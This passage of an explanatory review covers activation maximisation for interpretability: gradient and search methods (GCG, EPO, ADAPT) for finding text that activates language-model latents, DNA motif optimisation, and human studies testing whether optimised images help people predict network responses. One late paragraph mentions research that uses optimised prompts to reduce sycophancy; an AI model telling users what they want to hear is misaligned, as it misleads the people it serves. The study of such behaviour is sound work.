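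Sampling from q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)), as Zhou and colleagues do for images, would keep that variation. In this example, with β set to 1, each sample is a natural series with the peak added. A diffusion model trained on signals could provide p(x) when the data aren't Gaussian. Either way, all of the peak except the 250th point comes from the prior, and replacing the other 499 points with those of another series wouldn't change the output.

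## How can text and other sequences of symbols be optimised?

Gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter or a reading in a time series slightly higher, and the result is still an image or a time series, but text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each position holds exactly one token. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, while nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red".

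Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learnt in training. A researcher could run gradient ascent on these numbers, but the result rarely matches any token's embedding. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small network trained on image captions. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word was only 0.24, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each optimised embedding with its nearest word, the activations were lower than those from a simple search through existing text.

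### A gradient for every token

Gradients can still help to choose between tokens. A one-hot vector x represents a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. If M is the matrix that holds one embedding per row, the product

e = xM

picks out the chosen token's embedding. This gives the same result as looking the embedding up in a table, but a multiplication has a gradient with respect to every entry of x, including the zeros. If g is the gradient of the activation a with respect to e, and e_v is the embedding of token v, then

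∂a/∂x_v = e_v · g

The estimated effect of replacing token u with token v is therefore

a(v) − a(u) ≈ (e_v − e_u) · g

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position, which is enough to rank every replacement of a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, but only about 500,000 of them differ from a given prompt by one token.

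Suppose the neuron with weights (3, 4) reads one token from a vocabulary of three, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The gradient with respect to the embedding is (3, 4), so the one-hot gradients are 3, 4 and 1. These equal the tokens' activations because the neuron is linear. Ascent on the embedding, with the penalty used earlier, would end at (3, 4), which isn't the embedding of any token in the vocabulary.

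For a nonlinear target the estimate can be useless. Suppose the neuron subtracts 3.5 from its sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the token at (0, 1) then activates it, with a value of 0.5. At (1, 0) the activation and the gradient are both zero, so the estimated effect of every replacement is zero, which gives no basis for choosing one to try. Much the same problem arises when a latent responds to a single rare word in a vocabulary of many thousands.

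### Blending tokens

One group of methods lets the entries of x take values between 0 and 1 during the search, then reduces each position to a single token. Poerner and colleagues first removed the one-hot restriction, which allowed entries to become very large or negative. Applying a softmax makes the entries positive and sum to 1, so each position holds a weighted blend of tokens. However, the best blend may combine many tokens, and the one with the largest weight may have little effect by itself.

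The Gumbel-softmax addresses this by adding random noise and a temperature. If p_v is the weight of token v in the blend, the network receives

q = softmax[ (log p + η) / τ ]

η_v = −log(−log u_v)

where each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, the token with the largest entry in q is a random draw from p, so a token with a weight of 0.3 comes first 30% of the time. The temperature τ controls how evenly q spreads its weight. Leaving out the noise, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first rises to 0.999. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can explore blends, and lowers τ until each position holds practically one token.

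Poerner and colleagues tested this on a model trained on 566,435 photograph captions. One part of the model predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the photograph. They optimised inputs to activate 160 randomly chosen output neurons and compared these with the most activating phrases in a large corpus of similar text. The Gumbel-softmax produced significantly higher activations than corpus search in both parts, while the simpler forms of ascent performed worse than the Gumbel-softmax.

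For the neuron that predicts the word "race", corpus search returned "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Optimisation produced a string of words about both horses and motorcycles, with an activation of 13.32. The corpus example had missed the second kind of race. In the part that predicts visual features, the optimised inputs rarely contained function words such as "a" and "and". Corpus examples contain them because ordinary captions do, so corpus search alone could suggest that this part of the model uses them.

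The method worked less well on BERT, a much larger language model from Google. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron. The search often ended with a lower activation than the starting sentence, which it should have been able to match or beat. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 and turned the sentence into gibberish. Some runs failed even when only one word could change.

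To find out why, Bäuerle and Wexler tried every token in the vocabulary at one position. "Hands" activated the neuron most, but the blend had given it a very low weight, and by the end only three word fragments remained as options, all of which hardly activated the neuron. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly while the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not, and gradient ascent is unlikely to find a peak that narrow.

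They had more success with inverse optimisation. They recorded all of a layer's activations for one sentence, then changed a random sentence of the same length until it produced similar activations. This recovered much of the original sentence, particularly from early layers. Sentences recovered from some later layers had "interests" in place of "duties" and "venues" in place of "sites", which suggests that those layers represent meaning more than exact wording. Matching a whole layer is probably easier because its activations contain information about every position, whereas a single neuron may respond to one token and provide no information about the others.

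*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses blended tokens to find a description instead of an input. A language model takes a label such as "Animal" and predicts which tokens in a text will activate a latent. The prediction error has a gradient with respect to the blend of tokens that forms the label, so gradient descent can improve the label directly.

### DNA sequences

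Blends are easier to interpret in DNA, which has four letters. Proteins bind to short patterns called motifs, which biologists describe with a probability for each letter at each position. A relaxed DNA sequence has the same form, so it can be meaningful before each position is reduced to a single letter.

*Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* (2020) applies activation maximisation to a network trained on mouse DNA. The researchers optimised a sequence to maximise the output for a line of embryonic stem cells. The result contained patterns repeated at random places, like the scattered pieces of bell pepper in optimised images. They used a program called Tomtom to compare the sequence with a catalogue of known motifs, which few other kinds of data have.

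*Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks* (2017) starts with a real sequence and looks for what is common to all the sequences that would give a chosen layer approximately the same activations, rather than relying on one optimised sequence. The layer depends on a G at the seventh position if nearly all of these sequences have one there, but not if all four letters are about equally common at that position.

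### Swapping tokens and extending prompts

More recent methods for language models keep a real token at every position throughout the search. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeats four steps:

1. Compute the one-hot gradient for every token at every position of the prompt.
2. At each position, list the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
3. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a token from that position's list.
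4. Run all the candidates through the network and keep the one with the highest activation.

The fourth step corrects many of the gradient's errors because it measures the activation of each candidate, but it can't find a good token that is missing from the gradient's list.

*ADAPT* tests how well gradients estimate the effect of replacing a token, using 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by this estimate, those near the bottom improved the activation about as often as those near the top, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The researchers then drew replacements from the tokens that the model gave a high probability in that position. Many of these also improved the activation despite ranking poorly by the gradient estimate, and the lowest-ranked ones were mostly punctuation and formatting.

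The outcome also depends on chance and on the starting prompt. The researchers ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents chosen to be harder than average. The highest and lowest results from the same prompt differed by a median of 20% of the activation of the strongest dataset example. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

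Beam search needs no gradient. It extends a set of short sequences one token at a time, choosing from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the sequences with the highest activations. The version in *ADAPT*'s comparison, called BEAST, keeps 128 sequences and tries 32 continuations of each, for 4,096 candidates per step. The search is fast because a single forward pass gives both a sequence's activation and the predictions for its next token.

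The weakness of beam search is that it never changes earlier tokens. *ADAPT* measures a latent's activation at the last token, and each added token becomes the new last token. If a latent responds to just one word, beam search has to keep adding that word at the end, even if changing the text before it would raise the activation more.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Prompts from GCG are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore added a penalty for improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

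L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H( m(t_≤i), t_{i+1} )

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the target's activation, and m(t_≤i) is a language model's prediction for the next token given the tokens so far. H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that follows. It is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001, so the language model acts as the prior.

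Two prompts for the same neuron in the language model Pythia-12B show how λ changes which prompt scores higher. "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" has an activation of 4.95 and an average cross-entropy of 4.4. "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" has an activation of 6.78 and a cross-entropy of 9.6. The second prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (5.8 against 4.5), but the first scores higher at λ = 1 (0.5 against −2.8). The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.36.

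The best value of λ varies between targets, so EPO searches with eight values at once, spaced between 0.1 and 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In every round, EPO makes 32 variants of each prompt by gradient-guided swaps and picks the best of the 256 for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it chooses a random λ, keeps the prompt that scores best for that λ, and discards the other seven, which helps the search to escape from poor local peaks. After 300 rounds, the user can choose from prompts that range from fluent ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations. GCG is the special case of EPO with one prompt and λ = 0.

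Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combining phrases, as in "ie for example", activated it especially strongly. Few people would write that, so a dataset search is unlikely to find it. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is typical of real text, the optimised prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training data. A single run would have been unreliable, because the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random starts, and below about 5 the neuron also responded to text unrelated to examples.

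EPO's advantage over dataset search was smaller in a broader test. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens. EPO found much stronger responses when they allowed any prompt, but dataset search did slightly better when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. For these directions, much of EPO's advantage therefore comes from text unlike the training data.

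A prompt with a low cross-entropy can also be uninformative. For a neuron in layer 22, the strongest prompt with an acceptable cross-entropy was "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a". It is about as probable as many real snippets of that length, but a reader can learn very little about the neuron from it.

### ADAPT

The ADAPT method combines beam search with token swaps. It starts with single tokens and extends them, but also inserts tokens in the middle of a sequence, which ordinary beam search can't do. It divides the sequences into three groups that never mix, so copies of one early success can't fill the whole search.

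The search then improves ten prompts for 25 rounds. Each round has an equal chance of using gradient-guided swaps or replacements drawn from the model's predictions, which can include useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. Each group keeps its two best prompts, and the remaining places go to the candidates that have improved most on their group's previous best.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, which grows during the run:

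score = a − λ_t max(0, H − c)

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + e^{−s(t − t_mid)})

In this formula, a is the activation, H is the prompt's average cross-entropy, c is the threshold below which H is not penalised, and t is the round. The penalty grows fastest at t_mid, at a rate set by s. In the experiments, λ_max was 3. The search can therefore pass through gibberish early on, before the penalty pushes it towards more probable text.

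*ADAPT* tests the method on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. The researchers chose latents that differ in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a longer passage. They used two measures to compare results across latents. The activation ratio is the latent's activation on the optimised prompt divided by its activation on the strongest dataset example. The activation rank is the place the prompt would take among the top 15 dataset examples, from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

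The table shows the percentage of latents on which each method reached a higher activation than each of the others:

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats beam search | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 |
| GCG | – | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| Beam search | 43.6 | – | 50.2 |
| EPO | 36.8 | 49.8 | – |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which explains why combining them helps. On average, ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

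The comparison is not entirely even. GCG ran for 50 rounds and ADAPT for 25, but ADAPT also ran a beam search first, so part of its advantage may come from trying more prompts. The ranking also ignores fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because much of its search goes towards more fluent versions of a prompt. And all the latents come from one small model.

A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU, which is convenient for a few latents, but one run for each latent in an autoencoder with 16,384 would take about 15 days. A dataset search still takes less compute for surveying a whole autoencoder, because it can record the activations of all the latents in a single pass through the text.

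Optimisation can also answer questions that a dataset search can't easily answer, such as what activates two latents at once. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, combined two activations with a formula that *ADAPT* also uses:

( f_i^0.1 + f_j^0.1 )^10

The result is 8,192 if both activations are 8, but only 16 if one is 16 and the other is zero, so the search strongly favours prompts that activate both latents. *ADAPT* reports a prompt containing "Stark magnet" for a pair of latents that respond to Marvel films and to magnets, since Tony Stark is a character in those films. Some pairs cannot be activated together, particularly when each latent responds to a different single token in the same position.

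### Does the prompt need to be fluent?

Thompson and colleagues wanted fluent prompts because people have to interpret them. As with images, an unrestricted search almost never produces a natural input. They also found that prompts were easier to understand when a larger language model judged their fluency, but they didn't measure this with readers.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) say in *ContextBench* that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use a model, and may reveal more about how it works in general. They tested several methods on 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that is predictable because it repeats itself.

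Two of the methods were their own extensions of EPO. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to the language model GPT-4o, which writes new ones in natural language. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the latent most, and a few others, and has a second model rewrite the rest every 15 rounds. Both can change several tokens together. This helps when a word consists of two tokens, because changing either one alone would spoil the word, so the search would reject the change.

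EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of the latents, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%. All three beat the strongest dataset examples on about 95% or more. The fluency limits lowered EPO's average activation ratio only slightly, from 3.3 over all its prompts to 3.1 over those within the limits. However, the upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, is generous. At that level a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,100, and Thompson and colleagues had treated 6 as the limit of ordinary text.

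Some of the optimised prompts corrected misleading impressions of what a latent responded to. Dataset examples for one latent suggested recent celebrities, but optimisation found that famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent's automatically written description was wrong, and the optimised prompts showed that it mostly responded to the number 1. These cases support using optimisation alongside dataset examples. They don't show that the prompts needed to be fluent, because Graham and colleagues didn't check whether less fluent prompts would have led to the same conclusions.

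The win rates in *ContextBench* and *ADAPT* also seem to conflict. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, while GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in *ADAPT*. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two papers set up their comparisons. *ContextBench* ran GCG with one prompt at a time against EPO's eight, and discarded the many GCG prompts that fell outside its fluency limits. *ADAPT* gave GCG six independent prompts and didn't take fluency into account. Neither result isolates the effect of a fluency penalty.

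*ADAPT* tests that effect more directly by adding the penalty to GCG and changing nothing else. The penalty might help by steering the search away from poor local peaks. The researchers tried λ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the 50 harder latents, and larger values led to lower activations.

The other possible benefit is that the prompts are easier for people to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, compared prompts from plain GCG, GCG with λ = 1, and ADAPT for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the dataset examples that activated it most strongly, and the three prompts in random order. They scored a prompt 1 if they saw no pattern in it, 3 if the pattern was clear only with the explanation, and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the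 agreement expected by chance.

For plain GCG, activation correlated with interpretability (r = 0.645). Nearly all prompts that produced a higher activation than the strongest dataset example were easy to interpret, even though the search didn't encourage fluency. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher. These results are good evidence that gibberish can still contain a recognisable pattern. For example, if a latent responds to magnets, a prompt full of words about magnets makes this clear even if it isn't a sentence.

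The sample may exaggerate the correlation. The researchers chose 50 of the 60 latents with a weighting towards hard cases in the last three layers, then added ten whose activation ratio was above 1. Adding cases from the successful end of the range tends to increase a correlation. The raters also knew what each latent was supposed to respond to, so they judged whether a prompt matched a known answer. Fluency might matter more to someone who has to work out what an unexplained latent responds to without that help.

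The penalty in the rating study may also have been too weak. Its effect depends on the size of the activations, which *ADAPT* reports are typically much higher in later layers. If a latent reaches 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 at λ = 1 improves the objective by only 5% of the activation. For the Pythia neuron, with activations of 5 to 7, the same improvement would equal most of the activation. Raters did not judge prompts made with larger values of λ. *ADAPT* uses a penalty of up to 3, so its better ratings can't be evidence against fluency.

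Shabalin and colleagues had mixed results when they applied EPO to latents of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the prompts that activated it most just repeated the word, and more fluent prompts that activated it less were easier to read. For latents that depend on only the last few tokens, they could easily raise the penalty, but the more fluent text before those tokens did not help them interpret the latent. That text came from the prior, like the parts of an optimised image that a generator fills in. To activate two latents on the same token, they had to make the penalty very small.

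The prior can also favour odd text. Gemma gave a high probability to fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured prompts that began with them. Shabalin and colleagues solved this by placing the standard opening of a chat message before every prompt. They also point out that maximising fluency finds peaks in the distribution of text instead of typical samples, the same problem that led Zhou and colleagues to sample images.

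Fluency has a clearer purpose when someone intends to use the prompt as an instruction. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) searches for natural-language prompts, with adjustable fluency, that steer a model away from unwanted behaviour. These prompts reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) substantially more than handwritten ones did. A fairer test of whether fluency helps interpretation would be to give readers prompts with similar activations but different cross-entropies, without an explanation, and ask them to predict which new sentences activate the latent.

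## Do optimised inputs help people predict what a network responds to?

Researchers have run prediction tests of this kind on optimised images since 2020. A participant studies reference images for a channel, then sees two new photographs and picks the one they think activates the channel more. Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so anything above that comes from the reference images or from clues in the two photographs.

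In a test with two options, scores overstate how often people know the answer, because guesses are right half the time on average. Someone who knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2 on average. On this simple model, a score of 82% means knowing the answer in 64% of the trials, and a score of 65% means knowing it in 30%.

### Optimised images against photographs

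*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on channels inside a network. The test used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and optimised images made with the method and settings from *Feature Visualization*.

One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the channel, and the other showed nine that activated it least. These reference images were either optimised or natural. The two images participants chose between were always photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations across a set of 50,000. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 3 with each answer and then learnt whether they were right.

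Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They scored 82% with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and very confident much more often with photographs than with optimised images. Photographs worked better in most layers.

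The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and covered 80 channels, including 20 from the first experiment. The experts did not do significantly better than the others. Borowski and colleagues also varied the number of reference images. The table gives some of the scores from both experiments in per cent, with a margin of two standard errors:

| Reference images | Optimised | Photographs |
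|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Second experiment, one strongest | 65 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

In the second experiment, the score for optimised images was 10 points lower, although the presentation was the same and the score for photographs hardly changed. The 82% may therefore be too high. Showing eighteen reference images instead of one raised the score by 18 points for photographs but only 7 for optimised images, possibly because irrelevant details differ between photographs, so people can compare several to see which details to ignore. Optimised images contain fewer irrelevant details.

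Published galleries of optimised images often show channels that researchers picked for being easy to interpret. The first experiment included nine such channels, and participants did only slightly better on them than on randomly chosen ones. They still scored higher with photographs than with optimised images.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between some channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. Another channel had the opposite result. Participants' opinions also varied, and some found the optimised images exhausting to interpret.

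One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the reference photographs come from the same extremes of activation as those in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs, so a test should use natural inputs. This is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to explaining behaviour on natural inputs.

The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation when activation reached natural levels, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

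### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose the right photograph without knowing which part of it activates the channel. After seeing nine photographs of dogs, they will pick the photograph of a dog, whether the channel responds to ears, fur or grass. Supporters of optimised images claim that these images show what causes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this claim.

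Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel. Each copy had a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering part of the image. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows what the channel responds to should pick the copy in which that feature is still visible.

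Five groups of 50 online participants took the test, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. The group that saw optimised images scored 67%, compared with 60% for the group without reference images. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area, and they scored 66% to 67%. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

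People can do fairly well at this task without knowing anything about the channel. Always picking the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%, as did always picking the copy in which the square hides the area with less contrast. People shown optimised images scored about four points higher than these simple rules.

Photographs lost their advantage over optimised images in this test. This may be because both copies come from the same photograph, so participants can no longer pick the answer by its general resemblance to the reference images. But scores for most channels were close to chance, and a test that hard may not reveal small differences. The results of the mixed condition are also disappointing, since researchers often look at optimised images and photographs together, hoping they complement each other.

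### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used GoogLeNet, which was already an old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first test on nine networks. These had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. About 30 people answered questions on each of 767 channels and neurons, which gave 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks.

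Participants scored about 80% on every network when they had photographs as references. None of the larger or more accurate networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Optimised images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tested both.

Poor settings are unlikely to explain this result. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the settings developed for GoogLeNet didn't suit other networks, so they adjusted them for every target. They continued each run until the gradient levelled off. They also used a diversity term, which makes the images in a set differ from one another. They made this term as strong as they could while the images still activated the target at least as strongly as any photograph.

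Optimised images helped people predict the responses of ResNet-50 substantially more when the network had been trained to resist adversarial examples than when it had been trained in the ordinary way. This fits the earlier evidence that the noise in optimised images comes partly from the same sensitivity that makes adversarial examples work.

Participants' confidence was also a less reliable guide to their accuracy when they used optimised images. Their more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when they used photographs, but for two networks at most when they used optimised images. Feeling sure of what an optimised image means is therefore weak evidence of being right.

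The researchers then asked people harder questions about ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions. They kept the same reference images but took the photographs in the question from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very end, so about 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs activate the target more strongly. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimised images. The high scores on the easier questions therefore depend on showing people the most extreme photographs in the dataset.

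Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether the harder version is unfair. If a target responded to one kind of input at its peak and another at lower levels, references from the peak could not prepare anyone for the lower levels. They reject this objection because the distribution of activations has a single hump that tapers off smoothly. That doesn't quite answer it, since different kinds of input can have overlapping activations that add up to one hump. The face detector that Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled, for example, responded to human faces at one level and to dogs' faces at a higher one. Even if such differences explain part of the drop, a person who sees only the peak still can't predict what happens below it.

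### Replacing the participants with a calculation

Testing every channel in GoogLeNet with people would cost around 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore wrote a program that takes the test. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, q⁺ and q⁻ the two photographs in the question, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

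p = σ( (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / α )

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

where σ is the sigmoid function and α is 0.16. The paper prints α as a multiplier, but p could then never exceed 0.65, and it reports average scores of 0.99, so the software presumably divides by it.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.5. Then Δ⁺ is 0.3, Δ⁻ is −0.15, and p is 0.94. Averaging p over 20 questions gives the target's Machine Interpretability Score.

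The score correlates with people's results at 0.80 across individual targets. Since each human result is an estimate from about 30 answers, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to predict new results. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested targets with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 more people. As predicted, these participants did best on the targets with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

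The calculation only compares how alike the images look, yet it predicts human scores almost as well as the noise allows. This raises a doubt about the test, because people may also be matching pictures without working out which feature matters. It would also help to explain why photographs do so well as references, since a photograph usually looks more like another photograph than an optimised image does.

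Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a program, which let them test more than 70 million targets in 835 networks, using photographs as references. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (r = −0.54). They also trained a ResNet-50 and measured it after every pass through the data. Its score peaked after the first pass and then declined. They suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replace them with more complex ones. But if people do the test by matching pictures, some of these differences may reflect how similar the photographs that most strongly activate a target look to one another.

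In a smaller check that used optimised images as references, the program's average scores for each network correlated with people's at 0.95. The program could therefore help compare optimisation methods more cheaply than experiments with people, although a method tuned to raise the score might just produce images that resemble photographs.

### Vision transformers and studies since 2025

Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study did not test optimised images for vision transformers. Their usual method gave incoherent images, and an existing method for transformers worked only if it added large amounts of noise, which they regarded as little better than a random search.

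Fel and colleagues' evaluation of MACO included a transformer, in a version of the test with covered photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that participants found the transformer significantly harder to interpret than the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. In one comparison, results with images made by the Fourier method did not differ significantly from results with no reference images. The study recruited its participants in 2023, so it doesn't cover newer methods.

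Görgün and colleagues gave participants in their VITAL study three other tasks: rating how well an optimised image matched a given word, rating how well it matched photographs that strongly activated the same neuron, and describing an image in their own words. VITAL outperformed MACO even in the last task, where participants had no label to guide them. This shows that people can recognise what is in the pictures, but none of the three tasks involves predicting a response to a new input.

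*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used natural examples rather than optimised images. Raters judged neurons and sparse autoencoder latents without knowing which were which, and found the latents more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Latents in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in early and late ones, and some represented things like the space between two objects.

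The automated score had shown no systematic difference between latents and the original neurons in an exploratory test on vision networks. This may be because DreamSim compares whole images, whereas the raters saw which patch of each photograph activated the latent most. If a latent responds to a small detail in otherwise unrelated photographs, marking the patch can make the pattern obvious to a person even though the photographs as a whole are dissimilar.

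*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out another way to pass the forced-choice test without understanding the target. In one example, the weakly activating references show that the neuron is not a corn detector, which is enough to choose between the two photographs even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If the test measured only understanding of the feature, participants should then score 50%.

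Borowski's results already suggested that people use this shortcut. Adding weakly activating references raised scores, and some participants said they could rule out one photograph by recognising it as the weakly activating one.

### Moderate activations and false alarms

Participants who sincerely try to identify the feature can still score highly with a description that is far too broad. Suppose a channel responds only to red peppers, and a participant concludes that it responds to food. The strongly activating photograph will contain a red pepper, and the weakly activating one will probably show something other than food, such as a car or a building, so the participant will choose correctly almost every time.

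*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises a similar weakness in studies of written descriptions. Raters in those studies usually judge whether a description fits the photographs that activate a neuron most. This measures only recall (how much of what activates the neuron fits the description), and only for the strongest activations. It doesn't account for photographs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

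They propose to measure the correlation across all inputs instead:

ρ = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a_i is the neuron's activation on photograph i, and c_i is 1 if the photograph fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. Their means are μ_a and μ_c, and their standard deviations are σ_a and σ_c. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show red peppers and give an activation of 1, while the rest give 0. "Red peppers" then has a correlation of 1. If 1,000 photographs show food, including the 100 that show red peppers, "food" has a correlation of only 0.30, although it fits every photograph that activates the neuron.

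Having three raters label every photograph in a dataset, for one neuron and one description, would cost about 600 dollars. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it may not contain a single example of a rare feature. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sample more often from photographs that are likely to contribute most to the sum, judging by the activation and by an automatic guess at whether the description fits. They then weight each sampled photograph to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. This needs about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

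The online raters also made careless mistakes about 13% of the time. If 10 of 10,000 photographs contain a feature, that error rate produces about 1,300 false reports of it and 9 correct ones. Combining several ratings of each photograph using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the feature is, reduces the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated descriptions in words, but the same measure could work for optimised images. Participants would study the images, then estimate how strongly each of a sample of photographs activates the target. Their score would be the correlation between their estimates and the real activations. The near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that participants would not score well. The correlation is also an imperfect measure of how well people predict moderate activations, because the photographs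 furthest from the average influence it most.

### Features that always occur together

In reply to all these results, defenders of optimised images argue that no number of natural examples can show whether a channel responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two usually appear together, whereas an optimised image might contain an eye without a face.

The standard test doesn't measure this knowledge. If the channel responds to dogs' eyes, the strongly activating photograph shows a dog's face, including its eyes, and the other photograph shows neither eyes nor a face. A participant who believes the channel responds to faces will therefore give the same answer as one who knows it responds to eyes.

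The test with covered photographs should be better at showing a benefit from optimised images, but they had no advantage in it. However, the square covers about a sixth of a typical input to GoogLeNet, so placing it over a dog's eye may also hide much of the face. In the other copy, the square is placed where it reduces the channel's response least, which is often the background. Both beliefs about the channel therefore lead to the same choice again. The result is evidence against the claim that optimised images generally help people understand causes better, but it provides little evidence about features this close together.

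A better test would separate the features on purpose. Participants could choose between a photograph of a dog with its eyes edited out and one with only the eyes left. Editing can also produce unnatural inputs, so the researchers would need to check that the network doesn't respond to traces of the editing.

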